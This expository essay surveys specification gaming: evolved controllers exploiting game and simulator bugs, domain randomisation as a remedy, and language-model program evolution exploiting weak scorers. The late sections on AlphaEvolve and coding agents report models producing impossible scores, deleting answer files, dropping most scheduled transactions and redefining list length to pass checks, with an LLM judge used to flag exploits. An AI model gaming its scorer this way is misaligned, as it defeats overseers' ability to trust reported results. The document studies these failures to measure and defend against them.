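In the Atari game Q*bert, the player's character jumps between platforms to complete a level while enemies chase it. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, evolved neural networks that played the game from the screen image. They used an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s that keeps one parent instead of a population of survivors. In each generation, the program made 798 copies of the parent, a network with 1.7 million adjustable numbers, added random noise to each copy, and let each play one game. It then moved the parent towards a weighted average of the 50 best copies.

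The weights depended on rank, and the best copy had a weight of only about 8%. A copy that came first with a million points therefore moved the parent no further than one that came first by ten points. The averaging could also dilute an exploit that only one copy had found, whereas in Sims's system a creature with a new exploit stayed in the population unchanged.

The networks found two ways to score without playing the game as intended. In the first, the character waited near the edge until an enemy was beside it, then jumped off, and the enemy followed and died. The network did this over and over. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the character lost a life but earned enough points for the kill to gain another. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, attribute the exploit to a known bug in which the game doesn't count the jump as a lost life. The exploit is a fitness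 loophole by the first account, because the game worked as designed, and a simulator exploit by the second.

Either way, it depended on the researchers' choice to let each game continue after the character died, so that networks could learn strategies that spanned several lives. If each game had ended at the first death, the jump would have earned only one kill.

The second exploit was a bug that nobody had reported before. The network completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, but the game did not move on to the second level. The previous record was around 24,000. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over repeatedly. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain the bug, and Lehman and colleagues report that the original developers of Q*bert, who had worked on a different version,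 did not know of it.

The bug was hard to trigger reliably. In the main comparison, only one of three five-hour training runs found it. The final network from that run averaged 263,242 points over 30 games, while those from the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Even the successful network scored low in 22 of its 30 games. It always took its highest-rated action, and the games differed only in their starting conditions, which included up to 30 initial steps of doing nothing.

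The average of 263,242 is therefore misleading, because it mixes eight games near a million with 22 low ones. Someone who watched one game had a 73% chance of seeing nothing unusual, and someone who watched three had a 39% chance. A researcher who looked only at the average would have concluded that the controller played very well, though the standard deviation of 433,050 was a clue that something was odd.

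### A move that crashed the other players

Sometimes an evolved controller exploits a flaw in its opponent's software. In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. Most students submitted programs that searched through possible moves, but one submitted an evolved neural network. According to Lehman and colleagues, the network often won by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

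This was easy because the network computed its move coordinates with an exponential function, so that it could reach a wide range of squares. An internal value of 5 would give a coordinate of about 148, and a value of 10 would give about 22,000. Storing a 22,000 by 22,000 board at one byte per square would take about 485 megabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer had in 1997.

Each opponent probably worked in practice games, because people and search programs play close to the existing pieces. The students could have avoided the crash by storing a list of occupied squares instead of the whole board. Evolution found the weakness without any information about computer memory, because networks that named distant squares won more games and so had more offspring.

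### StarCraft agents and the built-in computer player

Agents trained with reinforcement learning found similar faults in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in computer player controls the enemy. Dharna and colleagues collected two accounts from researchers who worked on the challenge.

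The designers rewarded the agents for damage to enemy health and shields. Some enemy units were Protoss, a race whose shields recover over time. The agents let these shields recover and shot them down again instead of destroying the units. *SMAClite* (2023), which introduces a lighter version of the environment, explains that the original divides the damage by the enemy's total health and shields, plus any bonuses, and multiplies by 20. Leaving out bonuses, immediately destroying an enemy with 50 points each of health and shields earns 20. Each time its shields fully recover, the agents can earn another 10 by shooting them down again.

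Shield farming is a fitness loophole, since shields are supposed to recover. Dharna and colleagues say the researchers patched it but do not explain how. *SMAClite* notes that the total reward can still exceed 20 because shields recover, so the patch may not have fully removed the incentive.

The agents also found a fault in the software that connected them to the game. If they ran outside the area in which they had control, the game returned their units to its built-in computer player, which fought well. The agents then earned a rising reward by winning battles they had stopped fighting. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary so that the built-in player could not take over.

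Dharna and colleagues place this exploit after the shield patch. But Jakob Foerster, the researcher who described it to them, places it in the first experiments, before the team added rewards for intermediate steps such as damage, so it may have come first.

Foerster's team had no warning like Feldt's. The reward rose as they expected, and they thought the agents were learning to fight until they looked at the battles. The published environment also limits a smaller form of automatic help. In the ordinary game, an idle unit fires back without an order when attacked. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) describes how the designers limited the built-in program's influence by changing the settings of the agents' own units, while leaving the enemy's units as they were.

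### Why ordinary tests miss these faults

A programmer can often detect a physics error without knowing how a creature will exploit it. For example, a frictionless pendulum gains energy when simulated with the Euler method. A test like this would not have revealed the overflow in Feldt's simulator, which could calculate millions of landings correctly and fail on the next. A shorter time step would not have changed this.

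Faults are also harder for evolution to find when the reward comes all at once. Sims's twitching swimmers could come to exploit a simulator error in small steps, but a five-in-a-row network that plays a move 1,000 squares away gains nothing if its opponent has enough memory for the larger board. Shield farming is an exception because agents can start by letting an enemy recover a few points.

A fault that can't be reached gradually may stay hidden until a better player finds it. The Q*bert bug appeared only after a network could complete the first level. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case in the dungeon game NetHack, in which agents had to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. Earlier methods often failed. A new agent was credited with success in 40% of its games, but it had stayed on the first level and eaten a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations. Monsters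 then changed their appearance at random, and the program recorded a success when one beside the agent looked like the Oracle. The earlier algorithms had not found this trick, but that was only weak evidence that the scoring was sound.

### Evolution as a software tester

Feldt's accident gave him the idea of using evolution to look for faults deliberately. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, tested 400 evolved brake controllers on the same 10,000 landings and mapped the share that failed on each. The map exposed problems in the requirements. Many controllers failed near the few combinations of mass and speed where the specification set a hook limit, which raised the question of whether the limit should vary smoothly. None of them broke the cable limit, so a cheaper cable might have been enough.

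Feldt's 2002 workbench searched for tests directly. It rewarded tests that showed the developer something new about a program, and the developer then judged whether the program had behaved correctly. In a case study it found faults in both a program and its specification, but Feldt had used it only on small problems.

Deliberate testing can also give evolution the gradual route to a bug that these faults lack. *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (Feldt, 2002) reviews work by Tracey and colleagues, who scored each input by how close it came to making a program break its specification. If an output must stay below 100, an input that produces 97 scores better than one that produces 90, although the program passes both tests. Selection can then move towards a failure before any input has caused one. In other work that Feldt reviews, evolved tests covered more of a 2,046-line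 autopilot program than random tests did, but the same method struggled with some very complex artificial programs.

Evolving controllers for some other purpose is a much less thorough way to test software. It exposes a fault only if the fault raises the score, and a person still has to notice and trace it. If Feldt's simulator had recorded a crash whenever a program returned not-a-number, selection would have removed those programs, and he might never have learned of the fault.

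## Noise as a remedy: a wheeled robot and a learned simulator of Doom

Feldt could repair his simulator only after he had traced the fault, and most of the other repairs also began when someone noticed strange behaviour. But a designer can use random variation as a remedy without knowing where the faults are. If a simulated robot's sensors, motors and surroundings vary a little between trials, a trick that depends on exact values will often fail, which lowers its average score.

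Researchers who evolve controllers for real robots had a practical reason to try this, because a controller that exploits its simulator is useless on a real robot. The reality gap is the loss of performance when a controller developed in simulation runs on a real machine. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss the performance gap and uses "reality gap" for the differences between the simulated and real worlds that cause it. If J_s(π) and J_r(π) are the expected scores of a controller π in simulation and in reality, the loss is |J_s(π) − J_r(π)|. Separating the loss from its cause is useful because a controller can do equally well in both worlds if it doesn't depend on the inaccurate parts of the simulator.

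### A Khepera robot at three noise levels

In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) evolved small neural networks to control a simulated Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. The Khepera has eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects and can also measure light. The researchers fitted the simulation to measurements of how the real robot's sensors and wheels behaved.

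They set two tasks. In one, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a 50-centimetre square arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. In the other, it had to drive towards a desk lamp. The score for the first task was

F = V(1 − √D)

where V is the total wheel speed and D measures how far the robot turned more one way than the other, both scaled. The formula has no term for collisions, because in such a cluttered arena a robot can go fast and straight only by avoiding things.

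Jakobi and his co-workers ran evolution at three noise levels: no noise, noise with the spread they had measured on the real robot, and noise with double that spread. They did five runs per level for each of the two tasks, 30 in all. Each run tested 1,000 controllers for two trials of 20 simulated seconds each. They then loaded the evolved controllers onto the real robot and scored each one out of 10, separately, for the quality of its behaviour in simulation and for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched it.

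| Task | Noise in the simulation | Quality in simulation | Match with the real robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacle avoidance | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Obstacle avoidance | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Light seeking | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Light seeking | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Over both tasks, the average match score was 5.9 without noise, 7.9 with measured noise and 6.1 with double noise. The two-point gain from measured noise is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. Bias is a bigger worry, because the researchers scored the matches themselves. They knew the scores were subjective but could not see how to score the matches objectively.

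One controller that evolved without noise turned exactly 90 degrees at every wall, so the simulated robot could circle the arena forever. A real robot never turns by exactly the same angle twice. If each turn is off by about 3 degrees at random, the heading is typically 10 degrees off after a dozen turns, which moves the robot about 9 centimetres sideways over the length of the arena. This controller also ignored the sensors on one side, so the real robot eventually hit things.

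Too much noise also produced an exploit. One light-seeking robot had a sensor on each side that drove the opposite wheel. When it faced the lamp directly, both sensors were too dimly lit to produce a signal, so the robot should have stayed still. In the simulation with double noise, random jumps in the readings often pushed both sensors over their threshold at once, which drove the robot forward. These jumps were too rare on the real robot to drive it forward steadily, and it jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the wall. Its behaviour in simulation scored 7, and the match between simulation and reality scored 2.

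Such a trick is sensitive to the noise level. Suppose the threshold is two standard deviations above a sensor's average reading when the noise is at its measured level. Each sensor then crosses the threshold about 2.3% of the time, and both cross it together about 0.05% of the time. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise raises these figures to about 16% and 2.5%, so the robot gets a push forward nearly 50 times as often.

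Both controllers are simulator exploits because they would fail in a simulator with accurate noise. The missing noise and the extra noise were both errors in the simulator.

### Jakobi's argument for varying the simulation between trials

Two years later Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, turned these observations into a general method. A simulator can't include everything or model anything exactly, but a controller will still work on the real robot if it relies only on the features that the designer modelled deliberately and tolerates small errors in them. Jakobi's method has three steps that make controllers that fail either condition score badly.

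1. The designer chooses a few interactions between the robot and its world that are enough for the task, such as how the infrared sensors respond to a wall, and models them. Jakobi calls these the base set. The program also needs many other values in order to run, and the designer fills these in arbitrarily.
2. The program varies all the arbitrary parts widely from trial to trial. A controller that relies on one of them does well in some trials and badly in others, so it loses to a controller that ignores them.
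3. The program also varies the base set from trial to trial, but only slightly. The variation has to be large enough to cover the errors in the model, and small enough that good controllers can still evolve.

The variation has to happen between trials as well as within them. The light seeker could rely on double noise because the extra noise was there in every trial. If some trials had been quiet, it would have stood still in them.

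Jakobi tested the method with a highly simplified simulation. A Khepera had to drive down a corridor past a light on one side, remember which side the light was on, and turn that way at a T-junction. Jakobi did not model the junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of the corridor, the program moved it into the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall. This left a false wall behind the robot where the first corridor should have been. Whenever that wall came within range of the sensors, they returned high, low or random values, depending on the trial. The program also varied the width and length of the corridors and the response of the sensors and wheels.

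The simulation was about 300 lines of code. A typical run lasted four hours and covered the equivalent of 17 months of testing on a real robot. Jakobi loaded one of the evolved networks onto a real Khepera, and it turned the correct way in all 60 trials. Twenty of those trials were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

In the other, harder test, a robot with a camera, hanging from a frame above an arena, had to approach a white triangle and not a white square while lamps flashed overhead. Researchers at the same university had evolved controllers for this task directly on the robot, which were about 80% reliable in steady light but failed completely under the flashing lamps.

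In Jakobi's simulation, a pixel that pointed at a black wall returned a brightness between 0 and 13, and a pixel that pointed at a white shape returned 14 or 15. If the program had always returned 7 for a wall, a controller could have come to rely on 7, so the values changed over time in some trials, changed as the robot turned in others, and stayed fixed in others. Pixels that pointed at the floor or ceiling could return any value. The evolved network reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials on the real robot. One of the five failures occurred while Jakobi was standing in the light during a repair to the rails.

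The two networks Jakobi tested did very well, but the results don't show what share of evolved networks would have worked as well. The method also made evolution harder. The type of network that had evolved on the real robot never became reliable in the randomised simulation, and he had to replace it with another type.

He also admitted that the arbitrary parts of a simulation can be hard to spot. A designer can't vary a feature without knowing it exists, so the method still requires some knowledge of the simulator, though much less than a direct repair does.

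### Too much noise or too little

In *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, Meeden (1998) summarised the earlier studies, including the 1995 experiments, as showing that noise should match reality as closely as possible. She concluded that if a perfect match isn't possible, too much noise is better than too little, because a learning algorithm may exploit regularities that exist only in the simulation.

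The 1995 marks give this rule little support. The average match was almost the same without noise (5.9) as with double noise (6.1), and the worst single result came from the double-noise simulation. The rule is more plausible for noise that changes from trial to trial, since a controller can't depend on it.

Meeden's own experiments examined the structure of noise. She recorded two real light sensors side by side and found that their readings often rose and fell together, with a correlation of 85% when a lamp was two feet away. Most simulators gave each sensor independent noise, so she split the noise into a part shared by all the sensors and a part specific to each. She then evolved Khepera controllers to face a light, first in simulation and then for a while on the real robot.

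At a noise level of 5%, the controllers that had started with partly shared noise reached an average score of 0.795 on the real robot, compared with 0.763 for those that had started with independent noise. At 10%, the scores were 0.770 and 0.757, too close to show a clear difference. Both kinds of noise gave better scores at 5% than at 10%, which suggests that 10% was more than the real sensors had. The experiment did not include a simulation without noise.

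Seth found in *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity* that noise could also change which strategy evolved. The battery of his simulated Khepera ran down unless the robot visited a black patch of floor in one corner, next to a light. Robots scored points for moving fast and staying away from walls, and those that recharged lived longer and so scored more. He evolved controllers in simulations with either high or very low noise, then analysed six robots from each condition.

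The robots from the low-noise simulations drove in straight lines and turned when they met a wall. In an arena that never changed, this happened to bring them back to the charging patch often enough. When Seth removed the light or the patch, they drove just as before. When he removed the walls, the one robot he tested reached the patch only once in a series of trials.

The robots from the high-noise simulations used the light to find their way. They searched the corner when the patch was missing and circled when the light was off. They also evolved faster, and their controllers worked on a real Khepera without adjustment, while the low-noise controllers did not. Seth speculated informally that noise made the simple route unrewarding, so evolution no longer got stuck on it. He did not claim that noise made possible any behaviour that could not have evolved without it.

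### Evolving a controller inside a learned copy of Doom

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber used noise to protect a simulator from exploitation. Their simulator was a neural network that had learned to imitate a video game, whereas a physics engine follows equations that a programmer wrote. The game was a small scenario from the shooter Doom, in which monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs and the player steps left or right to avoid them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

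They first recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict, from the current numbers and the player's move, the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Together, the two networks could simulate the game without running it.

Inside the imitation, Ha and Schmidhuber then evolved a controller with 1,088 adjustable numbers. Their method, CMA-ES, draws each generation of controllers from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. In the conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), they report using 64 controllers per generation and averaging each one's score over 16 games.

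In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in a certain way, and neither trick is possible in Doom. The predicting network was trained only on random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random players rarely reach. The controller also received the predicting network's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine.

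Dharna and colleagues include the case in their collection alongside the hide-and-seek seekers that learned to surf on boxes. In both cases, the agents learned from a world that worked differently from the one the researchers intended.

#### Adding randomness with the temperature setting

The network predicted a range of possible next pictures, and the program drew one of them at random. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. The usual method is to raise each option's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the network gives a monster a 5% chance of starting to fire at some moment. A temperature of 0.1 lowers that chance to about one in six trillion, and 0.5 lowers it to 0.3%, while 1.15 raises it to 7% and 1.3 raises it to 9%. Higher temperatures also make the fireballs' paths less predictable.

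Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and ran each one 100 times in the actual game. The table gives average survival in time steps, with the standard deviation between games.

| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the actual game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
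| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random player | not applicable | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier result | not applicable | 820 ± 58 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the simulator did slightly worse than a random player in the game. At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did, so the controller could survive without a trick and had no chance to learn to dodge. At 1.15, the simulator was harder than the game, and the controller survived longer in the game than in training. At 1.3, the simulator was so hard that the controller learned less, although its results varied less from game to game.

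Ha and Schmidhuber needed the actual game to choose the best temperature, because the simulator's scores were highest where the real scores were lowest. Designers using Jakobi's method would have the same problem choosing the size of their random variations, except that they can use measurements of the real robot to estimate a sensible range.

Noise made the faults in the learned simulator harder to exploit but did not remove them. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repairing the simulator more directly. The trained controller would play the actual game, and the networks would learn from recordings of its play, which would include situations that the random recordings had missed.

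### What noise does to an exploit's average score

An exploit usually needs precise conditions, such as a 90-degree turn or one particular sequence of moves. Suppose it scores E when the conditions hold and L when they don't, and that they hold in a share p of the trials. If honest behaviour scores H every time, the exploit has the higher average only if

p > (H − L) / (E − L)

Noise lowers p, the probability that an exploit works. An exploit that scores twice as much as honest behaviour when it works, and nothing when it fails, has to work in more than half of the trials to score higher on average. One that scores ten times as much has to work in more than a tenth of them. Random variation that breaks both exploits in three trials out of four would therefore eliminate the first and leave the second in the population. If a collision error threw a creature 70 times as high as an honest jumper,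 the creature would still win even if the error occurred in only one trial out of 50.

The number of trials per controller matters too. If the exploit that scores double works in a fifth of trials, it beats the intended behaviour 20% of the time when each controller gets one trial. With ten trials each, the exploit must work at least six times to score higher, which happens 0.6% of the time. But ten trials take ten times as much computing as one.

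### Randomised simulation on recent robots

Roboticists now call the method domain randomisation, and many routinely use it to train controllers by reinforcement learning. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) shows that a controller trained without it can score well in simulation and still fail on the real robot. The researchers trained one controller with no randomisation or noise and tested it in an equally clean simulation. On one level of the test, it completed 95% of its runs, compared with 91% and 94% for two controllers trained and tested with randomisation. On the real bicycle, controllers trained without randomisation vibrated strongly and fell over at once.

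The clean controller had an easier test, so its high score is not surprising. The result also doesn't prove that it had learned an exploit, because it may just never have been exposed to the delays and vibrations of a real machine. Either problem produces a high score in simulation and a failure in reality, and noise is a remedy for both.

What the designer randomises also matters. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) studies robot arms that learn from simulated images. It reports the largest gains from varying the camera position and table height, and smaller gains from varying the background, lighting and clutter. Varying all five together gave the best results on the real robot.

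*AffordSim* (2026) describes a test of how widely to vary the starting position of a banana in training for a real robot arm that had to put it on a plate. The best control method succeeded in 10% of trials without variation in training, 30% with a range of 10 centimetres, 50% with 20 centimetres, and 40% with 30 centimetres. Each setting had only ten trials, so the drop from 50% to 40% reflects one additional failure. The wider ranges also had more training examples, which may account for some of the gains beyond 10 centimetres.

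Even when wider variation doesn't stop learning altogether, it tends to make the controller cautious and less precise on the real robot. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* explains that this happens because a controller trained on very different versions of a robot tends to choose actions that are safe for all of them. For precise tasks, the textbook recommends measuring the robot's important properties first and then randomising only what remains uncertain. This resembles Jakobi's division between a modelled base set and everything else.

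### Faults that random variation leaves in place

Noise fails when the exploit works in every version of the simulation, because p then stays at 1. The energy gain from the Euler method is an example. In the earlier case of a part that twitches five times per second, the integrator adds energy about five times as fast as drag removes it. If a designer varied the drag by half in either direction, the part would still gain energy in every trial. Halving the time step in some trials would not help either, because that only halves the rate at which the integrator adds energy.

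Fitness loopholes are even less sensitive to noise. A tall tower still falls over if it starts each trial with a different random lean, and a larger lean only makes it fall sooner. Feldt's brake controllers could return not-a-number regardless of the aircraft's weight.

Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the same point about robot training in *PolySim*. Varying friction or mass within one simulator leaves its contact calculations and integrator unchanged, so every random version has the same faults. They therefore trained a single controller for a humanoid robot in IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis at once. They tested it in MuJoCo, which they had not used for training, and counted a movement as a success if the body's average position error never exceeded half a metre. Its success rate was 52.8% higher than that of a controller trained only in IsaacSim. It also worked on a real Unitree G1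 humanoid without further training.

The comparison left out the usual random variation of physical parameters, so it doesn't show how much using several simulators adds to ordinary randomisation. But the reasoning fits the measurements of a swinging metal ball, which gained energy in Genesis and lost it in Isaac Sim. A controller that exploited the energy gain in Genesis would do worse in Isaac Sim.

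Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that a mixture of simulators has a smaller reality gap than any one of them, assuming that the real world lies closer to some mixture of the simulators than to any single one. That assumption is reasonable when the simulators' errors point in different directions. But if they share an error, for example because they all check for contacts only once per time step, the mixture has it too, and a controller can exploit it.

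## Evolving programs with language models: scoring errors in 2025 and 2026

Sims's mutations were random and did not depend on the code that calculated the score. Researchers now also evolve computer programs, and they often replace random mutation with a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text and code. The model rewrites a program, an automatic scorer runs the new version and gives it a number, and the model then rewrites the highest-scoring programs. The program's text is the genotype, and its behaviour when it runs is the phenotype.

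### A language model as the source of mutations

The best-known systems of this kind are Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor, AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The user supplies a simple starting program, some advice in plain language, and a scorer. AlphaEvolve gives some of the better programs to the language model, which writes altered versions, and their scores determine which become parents.

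FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve uses thousands of samples and evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, so one mutation can replace an entire strategy.

Georgiev and his co-authors mostly evolved programs that search for an answer. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it could, and it received that object's score. One call to the language model could therefore lead to a search through millions of candidates, which also makes rare scoring errors easier to find. A fault that affects one candidate in a million would have turned up in about 3% of Sims's runs, but a single evolved program might hit it in under two minutes.

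The method works well on problems with a sound scorer. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of 67 problems and matched it for 36.

### GenProg and the empty list

Programs evolved by random mutation exploited scorers long before language models wrote the mutations. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code. As Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *GenProg*, it uses the software's existing tests to represent both the fault and the behaviour that the repair must preserve. It scores each program by the number of tests the program passes.

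Lehman and colleagues describe three cases in which this score failed:

- GenProg had to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. The evolved program always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.
- The scorer compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scorer then gave perfect marks to that program and all its peers.
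- The scorer limited how much processor time a program could use. Some programs slept forever, which uses none.

All three are fitness loopholes, but deleting the files caused damage that the evolved creatures could not. A falling tower raised only its own score and had to reproduce to spread. The program that deleted the files changed the scorer for every program, so they all scored the same and selection could no longer favour one over another.

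Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, found that weak tests had also distorted GenProg's published results. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 faults. For 37 of those 55, none of the reported repairs gave correct output even on the tests meant to check them. They had been accepted because some tests checked only whether the program finished without signalling an error. Qi and colleagues judged that GenProg had correctly repaired 2 of the 105 faults. Of the 110 repairs that passed proper versions of the tests, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program.

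When rerun with stronger tests on the faults it had repaired incorrectly, GenProg produced no repairs. One likely reason is that most of the faulty programs failed only one test. A partial repair scored no better than no repair, so selection could not build a fix in steps, and deleting code was an easy way to pass the failing test.

### Twenty-six circles in a square

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) measured how often a modern system exploits its scorer. The task was to fit 26 circles without overlaps into a square with sides of length 1, making the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best human result the paper cites is 2.6340, and AlphaEvolve had reached 2.6358.

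Simple geometry limits how high a valid score can go. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, the area of the square, so the sum of the squared radii is at most 1/π. For a fixed sum of squares, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, which gives

Σr ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

Ishibashi and colleagues used a coding agent to make each mutation. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run programs and correct its own work over many steps. Each agent worked in its own copy of the project, including the evaluation code. The researchers tested two OpenAI models, gpt-5.2-codex and the cheaper, weaker gpt-5.1-codex-mini, and gave every run 40 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

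In half of the settings, a second agent, always the weaker model, read each new program after scoring and judged whether it solved the problem or exploited the scorer. Programs flagged as exploits could not become parents. The researchers also varied whether agents could look through a database of earlier attempts. The table shows the results from two runs of each setting.

| Model | Judge | Database | Highest raw score | Highest score after exclusions | Programs per run | Flagged |
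| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger | Yes | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63110 | 568 | 16.6% |
| Stronger | Yes | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 338 | 7.8% |
| Stronger | No | Yes | over 10^10 | 2.63599 | 742 | not measured |
| Stronger | No | No | over 10^10 | 2.63599 | 452 | not measured |
| Weaker | Yes | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.61232 | 87 | 0% |
| Weaker | Yes | No | 2.62721 | 2.62721 | 101 | 0% |
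| Weaker | No | Yes | 2.63598 | 2.63598 | 90 | not measured |
| Weaker | No | No | 2.63586 | 2.63586 | 110 | not measured |

Without the judge, the stronger model's programs reached scores above ten billion for a quantity that can't exceed 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues do not explain how. They removed every score above 3 before reporting the best one, but that rule would miss a packing with slightly overlapping circles that scored 2.7. The winning scores were all close to AlphaEvolve's, so such a small cheat probably didn't decide the results.

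The paper's text gives a flagging rate of 8.2% (29 of 352 programs) for the setting that the table lists at 7.8%. The higher figure could be the rate from one of the two runs. Two runs are too few to show whether access to the database really doubled the rate.

The 0% for the weaker model has some independent support, because its runs without a judge never produced an impossible score. The judge was therefore probably not just missing exploits written by its own model. The weaker model wrote fewer programs, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If 7.8% of its programs had been exploits and the programs were independent, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be about 1 in 3,000.

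Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit scorers more often, but their evidence is two models on one problem. Small models can also exploit scorers. In *Evolution or Illusion*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found scorer exploits in programs that gpt-5-mini had written.

### What the judge achieved

Across the stronger model's four judged runs, the judge flagged about 236 programs and let no impossible score through. If all 236 had been blatant exploits, a judge that missed 1 in 100 would have let at least one through about 90% of the time, so this one was probably more reliable. The researchers do not report whether a person checked its decisions, so some flagged programs may have been legitimate, and some that passed may have been exploits with believable scores.

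The judge did not lead to better packings. In the paper's table, the stronger model's best score was 2.63599 with or without the judge when agents had no database, and lower with the judge when they had one, although the paper reports that this model did better with the judge. The weaker model did worse with the judge in both settings. Judging also used tokens, and the stronger model's judged runs produced about a quarter fewer programs.

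Ishibashi and colleagues expected a program with a huge false score to dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. But the runs without a judge still found excellent packings, possibly before the exploits appeared. The system also chose 30% of parents from the lower-scoring 80% of programs, and it split the population into five partly separate groups, which would slow the spread of a cheating program. Three of the four settings tested with the stronger model ended on the same score to five decimal places, so the problem may have been too easy to show how much a judge helps.

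Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that when one model supplies the reward for training another, the reward carries the judging model's blind spots. Program evolution with a language model as judge would have the same problem. If the judge always misses a certain type of exploit, selection would keep that type in the population while removing others.

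### Schedules that left out most of the work

An exploit did take over in the experiments by Oved and colleagues. They ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 separate runs for each combination and 200 rounds of mutation per run. One task was to schedule database transactions so that they finished as early as possible. A program received three workloads of 100 transactions each, and its score was

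10^6 / (1 + total finishing time)

The scorer checked that a schedule didn't list any transaction twice, but not that it included every transaction. The best program from a method called AdaEvolve scheduled one transaction from each workload and dropped the other 297. It scored 21,277, while the best complete schedule scored 4,386. The sorting program that returned an empty list also passed because its scorer didn't check for missing items.

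Only 2 of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with this exploit. Researchers in this field often report one to three runs. At that rate, a single run would have had a 5% chance of showing the exploit, and three runs about 15%.

A follow-up by Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, reran the winning programs and checked their output directly. In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all the programs had the score it produced. The exploit had also made AdaEvolve look five times as good as asking the language model for many independent programs. After the researchers removed it, AdaEvolve's advantage was 2%.

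Another task was to plan a cheap way of copying data between cloud data centres. The simulator took the price of each connection from data that the program submitted with its plan, so it priced a few plans at a fraction of their true cost. Running these programs again gave the same false price, and the researchers found the error only by comparing the submitted network with the real one. Cheney's soft robots similarly influenced their own simulations, because the size of a robot's body helped to set how accurately it was simulated.

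The audit also included the circle-packing task, with a scorer that checked the programs' output. None of the 120 winning programs had exploited this scorer. This suggests that the impossible scores in Ishibashi's experiment came from a weak scorer as much as from a strong model. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the models were different and the audited programs came from single requests to a model, not from agents that could explore the project's files.

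### What mathematicians met when they used AlphaEvolve

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The paper describes exploitation of the scorer as a frequent failure. One mathematician said that when a run seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating".

In one run, AlphaEvolve produced a program with a new type of list that had its own definition of length. AlphaEvolve can't modify the scorer, but this program didn't need to. When a scorer measures a list's length, it runs code that belongs to the list, and that code was part of the evolved program.

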